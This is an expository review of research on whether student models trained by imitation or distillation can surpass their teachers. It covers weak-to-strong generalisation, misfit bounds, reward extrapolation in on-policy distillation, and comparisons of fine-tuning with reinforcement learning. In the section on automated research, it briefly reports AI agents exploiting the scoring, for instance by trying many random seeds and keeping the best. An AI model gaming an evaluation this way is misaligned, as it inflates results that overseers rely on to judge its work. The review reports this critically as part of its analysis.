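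They also explain why a student might learn to combine facts at all. Memorising every two-hop example takes one entry per example. Looking up two single facts in turn takes one entry per single fact, plus some fixed cost κ for combining them. A student that prefers the more compact solution will combine facts when

number of two-hop examples ≥ number of single facts + κ

The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 single facts, so this condition holds unless κ is above about 25,500. Yet the student got only 34% of the questions right. Either combining facts takes a lot of capacity in such a network, or its training does not favour compact solutions in this simple sense. Research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that models often retrieve the intermediate entity correctly but fail to use it in their later layers.

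In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), a model of 8 billion parameters failed completely at two-hop questions when it had learned the two facts from separate documents and could not write out its reasoning. It had some success when the facts appeared in the same document or in the prompt. Facts known to different people will often be in separate documents, so a student may be worst at combining knowledge that nobody has combined before.

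Unfamiliar questions can also leave a student further behind its teacher. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model to copy Stockfish's moves after removing all positions with features that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens. On boards with these features, about 97% of the model's moves were legal, but only about 30% matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 56% on familiar positions. It did better on puzzles with these features, matching 68% of Stockfish's moves, compared with 71% on ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, 90% of its moves were legal and 2% matched. The model's knowledge of how pieces move carried over to new boards more reliably than its ability to choose good moves. Stockfish can search unusual positions as well as familiar ones,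 so the student had no weakness in its teacher to improve on there.

### When the majority is wrong

Low temperature makes a student worse on any question where the most common answer among its teachers is wrong. If 30% of teachers give the right answer and 70% share a misconception, a student that samples from their answers is right 30% of the time, while one that always gives the most common answer is never right. If a share m of the answers to a question is right, always giving the most common answer instead of sampling raises accuracy on that question by 1 − m when that answer is right and lowers it by m when it is wrong. The overall score improves only if the total gains across questions exceed the total losses.

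Selection can let a minority of teachers supply most of the answers. If 10% of the teachers are experts and each writes 20 times as much on the subject as a non-expert, the experts supply 69% of the answers. But a small group of prolific writers with a misconception can dominate in the same way, because each answer carries equal weight in the student's training regardless of who wrote it.

Language models are a practical example of teachers that share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. The models' average score was about 75%, so a student that perfectly imitated all 15 would score about 75% if it sampled from their answers and about 84%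 if it chose their most common answer, both below the best teacher's score.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this figure overstates what combining them could achieve. With 15 models choosing among four options, some right answers will be lucky guesses, and a student would still need a way to tell which answers were right. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair because they depended on a document the models had not received.

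Better teachers do not necessarily make voting more useful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance.

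Comparing models in pairs can still underestimate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all fail on only about 2%. Chen proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a larger group fails together.

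No method that picks one of the models' answers, including voting, could score above 94.8% on these problems. Such methods may fall far short of even that limit. On a separate mix of questions, Chen tried four ways of choosing which of 15 models should answer each one. The best captured only 9% of the possible gain over the best single model, which was indistinguishable from zero. One method asked a language model to choose, and it picked the same model every time. The 94.8% limit does not apply to a student that combines facts or learns the underlying rule, because such a student can give a right answer that none of its teachers gave.

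## Strong students with weak teachers

A student can correct errors that all its teachers share if it already knows something about the task. Premise 4 of the ceiling argument rules out such prior knowledge, but large language models learn a great deal from pretraining on ordinary text before they see a teacher's labels. Researchers call it *weak-to-strong generalisation* when such a student learns from a less capable teacher and outperforms it.

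### Weak labels as pointers

Suppose a small model labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 70% of them right. A large pretrained student already represents many properties of a review, such as its length, whether it mentions the actors, and whether the reviewer liked the film. Length might match the labels 51% of the time, mentions of actors 54%, and the reviewer's opinion 70%. Training on the labels only has to teach the student which of these properties to use, and the reviewer's opinion fits best. If the student can recognise opinions perfectly, it will then score 100%.

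This fails if the student can also represent what the small model would say about a review. The small model's answer matches the labels 100% of the time, so the student will learn to predict that instead. The forum post *weak to strong generalization* (2025) compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos, who could learn the typos only if they considered ungrammatical sentences. The post argues that the effect should therefore disappear once the student is far enough ahead of its teacher and has enough of the teacher's labels.

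### The original experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the idea at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples.
3. Fine-tune a strong pretrained model on the teacher's labels. This is the student.
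4. Fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see what it could have achieved.

The student sees no correct labels during fine-tuning, unlike the students in Lu and Liu's pretraining experiments, which also learned from real text. Burns and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

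PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, and 1 if weak labels work as well as correct ones. In one experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, taught two stronger networks. The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

| Student | Teacher | Student with weak labels | Same network with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% |
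| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% |

ResNet-50 gained 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1. ViT-B/8 gained 7.6 points but has a lower PGR because it could have gained 18.3.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The weakest teachers were roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. The tasks were 22 text-classification datasets, chess puzzles, and *reward modelling*, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

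| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Over 20% even for very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when student and teacher are close | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, rarely over 20% | No clear improvement |

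Training in small steps, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one, improved results in chess but helped little in text classification and not at all in reward modelling. Reward models improved by roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR when they first trained on the text of the replies, without information about which ones people preferred.

PGR leaves out what the student could do without the weak labels, so a positive PGR does not show that the labels were useful. In chess, some students with much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same pretrained model did with no fine-tuning.

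### Copied errors and the confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their teachers. If agreement is higher than the teacher's accuracy, the student must have copied some errors. Suppose a teacher is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The student copies 68 of the right answers and 17 of the errors, so it agrees with the teacher on 85 questions. It corrects the other 13 errors and scores 81, beating the teacher despite copying more than half of the teacher's errors.

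With ordinary training, students' agreement with the teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which means they copied some of its errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Students tended to pick up errors late in training. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points in text classification and 5 in reward modelling, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

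To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers:

(1 − α) × cross-entropy with the teacher's label + α × cross-entropy with the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

This is the same as training the student on a weighted average of the teacher's answer and its own rounded answer. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer. With α = 0, it would move towards 0.3. α starts at 0 and rises gradually during training, so the teacher's labels dominate at first.

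With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR in text classification from about 25% to nearly 80%. It reduced the student's agreement with the teacher mainly on questions the teacher got wrong. In a few cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, which on a yes-or-no task means the student corrected more of the teacher's errors than it copied. The method slightly hurt smaller students, probably because it also reinforces a student's own mistakes. It rounds the student's predictions so that exactly half of each batch is "yes", which makes sense only if about half the right answers are "yes".

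How much a student improves on its teacher depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes, as well as the number. In a test on science questions, Burns and colleagues built teachers that used only some of the student's internal features, so the student could reproduce their answers. Students trained on those answers were barely more accurate than their teachers. Students trained on equally accurate labels with random errors were far more accurate than the labels.

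### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a link between a student's improvement and its *misfit*, meaning how far its outputs remain from the teacher's after training. Write E(f, g) for the average squared difference between two functions. Then

E(student, truth) ≤ E(teacher, truth) − E(student, teacher)

If the teacher's squared error is 10 and the student's misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. In the simplest case, the student trains only a new final layer on fixed pretrained features. The teacher's error then splits into a part those features can express and a part they cannot. The student copies the first part and drops the second, which is the misfit.

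The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth and finds the best possible fit to the teacher. The student's set of possible functions must also be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. If the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, both the misfit and the gain are zero.

A large misfit can also mean that the student is too crude to learn the task. Charikar and colleagues account for this with a second bound. It adds an error term of order √ε for a student that can only come within ε of the truth, plus terms that shrink as the number of labels grows. In their experiments, the gain was close to the misfit.

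*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to cross-entropy and therefore to classification. It also dropped the convexity assumption for students that combine k models, but this adds an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

### Correction by well-labelled neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain why a teacher's errors should be hard to fit, which the misfit theorem does not. They trace the difficulty to the correct labels on similar inputs. Suppose a teacher labels any review containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative. It will wrongly label "an incredible waste of time" as positive. But suppose the data also contain four paraphrases with the word "horrible", all labelled negative.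 A student that treats the five reviews alike must give them all the same label. Answering "negative" matches four of the teacher's labels and answering "positive" matches only one, so the student could copy the teacher's error only by getting the other four reviews wrong.

The theory needs two conditions. The student must be *robust*, meaning that it usually gives neighbouring inputs the same answer. The data must also have *expansion*: any sizeable share u of the correctly labelled inputs must have neighbours among more than a share cu of the wrongly labelled ones. For a fully robust student that fits the weak labels well enough, Lang and colleagues prove that within each class

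student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α, the teacher's error rate in that class, is below one half. If α is 10%, c is 0.8 and the student disagrees with 10% of the labels, its error is at most 8%. If c is below two-thirds, the last term is positive and the bound is weaker.

They tested the "incredible" and "horrible" rule on film reviews, using a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representations. The table gives the student's highest error rate in five runs.

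| True class | Measured expansion c | Teacher's error | Upper bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The bounds, from a tighter version of the theorem, correctly indicated which class would improve. The student also did better than chance on reviews containing neither "incredible" nor "horrible", which the teacher had left unlabelled. But a student that only counts words could put all its weight on those two words and copy the teacher's rule exactly, without improving on it.

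*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and attributes the gain to examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern. The teacher can label these correctly from the easy pattern, which gives the student a chance to learn the hard one.

### Stronger students without pretraining

A student does not strictly need prior knowledge to outperform its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the second learns. The student's only advantage over the teacher is that it has more neurons.

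Such a student can improve on its teacher because it learns some patterns faster than others. After training for time t, it has copied a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of each pattern in the teacher's outputs, where ψ is larger for patterns that the network learns easily. At t = 5, it has copied 99% of a pattern with ψ = 1 but only 5% of one with ψ = 0.01. If the right answer consists of fast patterns and the teacher's errors mostly of slow ones, t = 5 is a good time to stop. By t = 500, the student has also copied 99% of the slow pattern.

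*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives formulas for the student's error at every stopping time, using approximations that closely matched simulations. A student that never stops training ends up with exactly its teacher's error. Stopping earlier can reduce the student's error to, at best, about the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could therefore produce a student with an error of about 0.01, but a teacher with an error of 0.9 could not produce one below 0.81. The improvement can be smaller when the right answer combines patterns the student learns quickly with ones it learns slowly, because no single stopping time suits both.

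Very weak teachers can be more useful in classification, where only the highest-scoring answer counts. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) analysed a teacher whose labels are almost random guesses. Depending on the conditions, the student either learns the task or also ends up guessing.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows in simulations that a student can beat even a well-tuned teacher if the student's pretrained features suit the task better. Students with poorly suited features never did so in these simulations.

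### How the effect develops during pretraining

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining, and trained each on labels from a teacher model of about one billion parameters. The tasks were to judge which chatbot replies were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, did not beat their teacher. Later ones did, and the improvement then levelled off.

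The students did best when a linear classifier could read the right answer from the pretrained model's internal activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, how well the classifier did this accounted for about 90% of the variation in students' performance. This fits the idea that weak labels identify a concept the student already has. But some of this correlation is expected, because the students were themselves linear classifiers trained on those activations.

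### Closing the gap with automated research

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at Anthropic with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 in five days.

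Several of the agents' methods used the student's existing knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how reliable the teacher was on each example and combined the teacher's label with the pretrained student's preference. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, favoured examples whose neighbours in the student's internal representation had the same weak label, which is broadly in line with Lang and colleagues' theory.

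The 0.97 probably overstates what weak labels alone can achieve. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so correct labels influenced their choice of method. They also found ways to exploit the scoring, such as trying many random seeds and keeping the best. The top method carried over to mathematics and coding problems. But when Wen and colleagues tried the method with the PGR of 0.78 on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained only 0.5 points, within the noise.

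### Did pretraining already supply the answers?

Burns and colleagues raised the main objection to their own experiments. Many of their tasks, such as simple science questions, had probably appeared in some form in the pretraining text, along with right answers written by people. If so, the student had also learned from people who were better teachers than the small model. It would then have beaten the small model without exceeding the limit set by all its teachers together.

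The AlexNet experiment is one reply to this objection. Its students had learned from images without class labels, so they had never seen the answers, yet they recovered 58% and 42% of the gap. Wen and colleagues designed their datasets so that a model could not solve them by remembering its pretraining data, and most existing methods still had a positive PGR, though only about 0.2. The objection does not apply to the random-feature proofs, since their students have no pretraining, but these proofs cover much simpler tasks.

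These replies show that a student can surpass its teacher without having seen the answers, but not that it could surpass people in the same way. Burns and colleagues point out that knowledge beyond the human level may be harder to draw out, because no pretraining text demonstrates it. A model trained on human writing may also find human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors. To test an extreme case of easy imitation, they added the teacher's answer to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so that the student could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

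## Going past the teacher by extrapolation or outside feedback

The students in the weak-to-strong experiments outperformed their teachers mostly by drawing on what they had learned in pretraining. A student can also outperform a teacher that started from the same pretrained model. One way is to work out how later training changed the teacher and push the student further in the same direction. Another is to use outside feedback, such as a unit test or the result of a game, which shows whether an output is right regardless of what the teacher would have done.

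### On-policy distillation, step by step

Much of the recent work on both approaches builds on on-policy distillation, which applies the idea behind DAgger to language models:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point.
3. Each token receives a score, log(teacher's probability / student's probability).
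4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.
5. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the token's score is log(0.8/0.5), or +0.47. If the student gives it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the score is log(0.03/0.3), or −2.30. The total score, averaged over the student's own responses, is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so raising the score brings the student closer to the teacher.

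*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared on-policy distillation with ordinary training on the teacher's text. The teacher had 30 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and both models came from the openly available Qwen3 family. The student's average score on four competition-mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.4% to 35.1% after training on the teacher's text and to 42.6% after on-policy distillation.

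### The reward inside distillation

Yang and colleagues also showed that on-policy distillation is a form of reinforcement learning. Write S(y), T(y) and Ref(y) for the probabilities that the student, the teacher and some third "reference" model give to a response y. Distillation maximises the average of log T(y) − log S(y) over the student's responses. Adding and subtracting log Ref(y) gives

E[log T(y) − log S(y)] = E[log(T(y) / Ref(y))] − KL(S ‖ Ref)

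The right-hand side has the usual form of a reinforcement learning objective for language models, a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reward is positive for responses to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the reference does. The reference cancels out, so the choice of reference model doesn't affect ordinary distillation.

It does matter once the reward has a weight λ other than 1. The objective becomes

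λ E[log(T(y) / Ref(y))] − KL(S ‖ Ref)

Collecting the logarithms turns this into log Z − KL(S ‖ S*), where

S*(y) = T(y)^λ × Ref(y)^(1−λ) / Z

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Z does not depend on the student, so the best possible student is S* itself. With λ = 1 it is the teacher, and with λ between 0 and 1 it lies between the reference and the teacher. With λ above 1 it lies beyond the teacher, on the side away from the reference. Yang and colleagues call this *reward extrapolation*.

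Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 40% of the time and further training has raised the teacher to 60%. With λ = 1.5, the right answer gets a weight of 0.6^1.5 × 0.4^(−0.5) = 0.735 and the wrong one gets 0.4^1.5 × 0.6^(−0.5) = 0.327. Rescaling these weights to sum to one makes the student right about 69% of the time. But the formula extends the teacher's change in whichever direction it went, so if training had instead moved the teacher from 40% to 60% on a wrong answer, the student would be wrong about 69% of the time.

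Extrapolation is related to low-temperature sampling. If the reference gave every answer the same probability, S* would be the teacher sampled at temperature 1/λ. With a real reference, the two can disagree. Suppose there are only two answers, and the reference gives one of them 10% while the teacher gives it 30%. Sampling the teacher at a temperature of 1/1.5 cuts that answer's share to 22%, because the teacher gives it less probability than the other answer, whereas extrapolating with λ = 1.5 raises it to 46%, because the teacher gives it more probability than the reference does. Extrapolation can therefore favour an answer that a majority vote would reject. It abandons premise 4 of the ceiling argument, since the reference model also shapes what the student learns. As a result, it also abandons premise 1, because the student no longer aims to reproduce the teacher's distribution.

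### How far extrapolation goes

In their main test, Yang and colleagues made two teachers, one for mathematics and one for programming, by training copies of the student with reinforcement learning. The reference was the original model. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model (all 4 billion parameters) | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
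| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, ordinary distillation (λ = 1) | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, extrapolation (λ = 1.25) | 48.0 | 62.1 |

Ordinary distillation reproduced the teachers almost exactly, and extrapolation went slightly past them. Yang and colleagues chose 1.25 after comparing several values on these same benchmarks, which slightly favours that value, but they kept it for all their later experiments. A single student that learned from both teachers scored 47.7% and 62.0%, still ahead of each teacher in that teacher's own field.

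Part of the extrapolating student's gain in mathematics may be improvement that its teacher would also have made with longer training. With a teacher trained for 1,200 steps instead of 500, the student's lead in mathematics nearly vanished (52.2% against 51.9%), although it still led by 1.2 points in programming. However, another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, while the student had needed 50 steps of distillation for its gain.

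Extrapolation also does not make up for a large difference in size. The 4-billion-parameter student of the 30-billion-parameter teacher improved from 42.6% to 45.3%, far short of the teacher's 59.7%. For small students of larger teachers, the teacher's earlier version worked better as the reference than the student's. The difference between two versions of one model reflects what training added, while comparing a large model with a small one also brings in their other differences.

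Setting λ to 1.5 could make results worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then favors tokens whose probability ratio is large for reasons unrelated to quality. Their extrapolating students also wrote longer answers, which complicates the comparison. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a version of the mathematics experiment and found that larger values of λ lowered accuracy when answers were limited to about 16,000 tokens, but raised it when the limit was about 32,000. More answers exceeded the shorter limit as λ grew.

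A teacher can also be built from the student model itself. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Stronger Teacher Within*, did this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many component networks for each token. They made a copy that used more components per token, repaired and improved it by distillation and reinforcement learning, and distilled it back into the original with extrapolation. The final models often outperformed these teachers while using fewer components per token.

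### Ranked demonstrations

Researchers in robotics and games had used a similar idea several years earlier. In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX starts with recordings of a task that someone has ranked from worst to best, and fits a reward function r to the situations s they contain. If recordings i and j have total rewards Σ_i r(s) and Σ_j r(s), the model's probability that j is the better one is

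exp(Σ_j r(s)) / [exp(Σ_i r(s)) + exp(Σ_j r(s))]

T-REX adjusts a reward function, r, until the probabilities computed from it fit the rankings of the demonstrations. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new player to maximise r. Suppose three recordings of a driving game cover 100, 200 and 300 metres, and the longer drives are ranked higher. A reward that increases with distance fits this ranking, and a player trained on it gets a higher reward for going past 300 metres. On Atari games and simulated robots, players trained with T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

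D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum published the same year, does not need the human ranking. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. This resembles Yang and colleagues' method, where the pair of models serves as the worse and better recordings. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* that a ranking is information that ordinary demonstrations do not contain. A ranking can also mislead, because if the drivers who got furthest also happened to keep left, the fitted reward may favour keeping left.

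### Which mistakes the student picks up

The 69% example suggests that extrapolation should amplify a teacher's mistakes, and Li and colleagues tested this. They trained teachers to make a known error, ending an eight-item list after the seventh item, in about a fifth of their outputs. The students almost never made this error at first.

After 42 steps of on-policy distillation, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05. Both losses are lowest when the student matches the teacher, errors included, so the difference is one of speed. If the teacher makes the error with probability q and the student with probability p, each visit to the decision pushes the student's log-odds of making the error by an amount proportional to

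Reverse KL: 2p(1 − p) × [log(q / (1 − q)) − log(p / (1 − p))]

Forward KL: 2(q − p)

For q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, these come to about 0.008 and 0.4. A student trained with reverse KL can hardly learn to do something it almost never does already. To check this explanation, Li and colleagues enlarged the reverse-KL update at that one decision to the size of the forward-KL update, and the students then learned the error. Actual training speeds did not follow the formula closely, because many decisions share the same weights.

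Reverse KL delayed the error but did not rule it out. Over 210 steps, three of eight runs with one pair of models learned it. The error also quickly became more common in students that already made it occasionally, even in as few as 0.1% to 0.3% of their outputs. One student started with the error in 1.3% of its outputs. Ordinary distillation raised that to about 19%, the teacher's rate, and extrapolation with λ = 1.4 raised it to nearly half. The formula for S* predicts about 43%. Tests that looked only at each student's most probable output often missed the error, because it appeared only when the student sampled.

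### Checking answers before and after imitation

The reward inside distillation measures only how two models differ. A verifier adds information about the task, and the simplest way to use one is to discard the teacher's wrong outputs before training the student. For the faulty adder that errs at random, checking each sum would remove about a tenth of the training examples and leave only right answers. For the adder with a fixed list of errors, the check would remove every example of about 1,277 questions. The student would have no wrong answers to copy, but it would get the missing questions right only if it had learned to add from the remaining examples.

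Sampling several answers to each problem keeps more of the hard problems in the data. If a teacher solves a problem one time in ten, ten attempts will include a right answer about 65% of the time. Problems the teacher never solves are still left out. Checking only final answers can also let through a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning.

Reinforcement learning removes this dependence on the teacher's successes, because the student tries its own outputs and the verifier scores them. But a student that starts out solving one problem in 10,000 will almost never receive a reward to learn from. Imitation can raise its success rate enough to make trial and error practical. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis combined the two in one algorithm, which compares its own performance with the quality of the expert's guidance and relies on its own experience where that guidance would add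 little. It earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement-learning method without an expert.

The best-known example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind presented in 2016. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate. A year later, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. At each move it searched ahead with its current network, and the network learned to predict both the moves this search selected and the eventual winner.

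For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. This network predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero's network was an imitator in one sense, since it learned to copy the output of a search. But the search, which the network guided, played better than the network alone and improved whenever the network did. The finished program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played its preferred move without search. The rules of Go supplied the outside feedback by determining who won.

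### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under changed rules

If imitation teaches a student to reproduce answers and reinforcement learning teaches it to get them right, the two methods should differ most when the task changes slightly. Chu and colleagues tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), where SFT means supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. In one task, a model had to combine four playing cards to make 24, with the jack, queen and king counting either as 10 each or as 11, 12 and 13. In the other, a model navigated city streets using either compass directions or "left" and "right". The researchers trained models under one rule and tested them under the other. The table gives success rates in per cent on the text versions.

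| Test with the changed rule | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

Fine-tuning made the models much worse at the changed task, while reinforcement learning made them better, though the gain in the card game was small. Reinforcement learning worked only after initial fine-tuning had taught the model to answer in the right format.

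Lin and colleagues dispute the general conclusion in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025). They returned to the card game and attributed much of the failure to training prompts that always stated the same rule, since a model can ignore an instruction that never changes. When they varied the instructions and included worked reasoning in the answers, fine-tuned models generalised about as well as those trained by reinforcement learning, or better.

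Comparisons on ordinary mathematics problems are also less clear. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student in several ways. On new problems from the training source, GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, scored 71.8% and fine-tuning scored 68.0%. On each of three other sets of competition problems, fine-tuning beat GRPO by one to two points, and on-policy distillation, which is also imitation, beat both. Chu and colleagues' result therefore seems to apply more to narrow demonstrations than to imitation in general.

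### New abilities or better sampling

Training can raise a student's score without teaching it to do anything new. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and training raises this to 75%. The untrained model would still find the answer about 91% of the time if it had 48 attempts and a verifier. Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with *pass@n*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in n attempts.

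*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) cites studies in which the original models match or beat their distilled versions when both have enough attempts, including *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge and colleagues, 2026). It also cites a study by Ding and Zhang that matched the gains of on-policy distillation without a teacher, by suppressing tokens to which the student gave a low probability.

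*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports the same pattern for students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. In all 27 comparisons, the student's success rate with one attempt after distillation stayed below its success rate with 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. This result is weaker than it sounds, because in the experiments without extended reasoning, even a perfect copy of the teacher would have stayed below that level for the two larger students. The teacher scored 59.5% with one attempt, while those students had already reached 64.6% and 73.6% with many attempts.

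Results on individual problems give better evidence. Problems that a student had never solved before distillation made up 23% to 60% of the total but contributed at most an eighth of the gain. The set of problems a student could solve at all grew clearly in only two cases. With extended reasoning, the largest student's pass@48 on AIME 2026, the hardest benchmark, rose from 40% to 70%. Without it, the smallest student's pass@32 on school mathematics problems rose from 74.5% to 94.5%, because that student learned to write its answer down.

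Tang and Yang designed an experiment in which the student clearly lacked the tested ability before distillation. The student had memorised 20 random tables, each of which turned two digits into a third, and could use the result from one table as an input to the next. It almost always failed on branching problems, which required solving two parts separately and combining the results. After distillation from a teacher that could solve branching problems, students solved 79.1% of those with branching patterns that neither they nor the teacher had trained on, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher lacked the skill.

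New facts were much harder to pass on. When the teacher knew five additional tables, its students correctly answered only 13.1% of simple questions about them. Switching from reverse to forward KL raised accuracy from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. Reverse KL gives little weight to answers the student rarely produces, which appears to have slowed the spread of these facts, just as it delayed the faulty lists in Li and colleagues' experiments.

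A test on real questions gave similar results. Distillation raised a student's score on recent competition mathematics from 17.4% to 23.9%, still well below the teacher's 43.8%. The student's score on facts from 2026 fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, even though the teacher scored 84.6%. Together, these studies suggest that much of the gain on familiar benchmarks comes from producing known solutions more reliably, but distillation can also teach a new way of combining known steps. Neither finding shows a student passing its teacher.

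### When following a better teacher lowers the score

A teacher can be better than its student overall and still give harmful advice along the way. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved that a small reverse-KL step towards a better teacher can reduce the student's expected reward. Their construction has three possible actions, as in this example:

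| | Excellent (reward 1) | Mediocre (reward 0.5) | Bad (reward 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Teacher | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

The student chooses the mediocre action far more often than the teacher, so a reverse-KL step mainly reduces that action's probability. In the idealised update that Agrawal and colleagues analyse, about 39% of the freed probability goes to the excellent action and 61% to the bad one. The student's expected reward falls at first, but it would reach 0.575 if training continued until the student matched the teacher.

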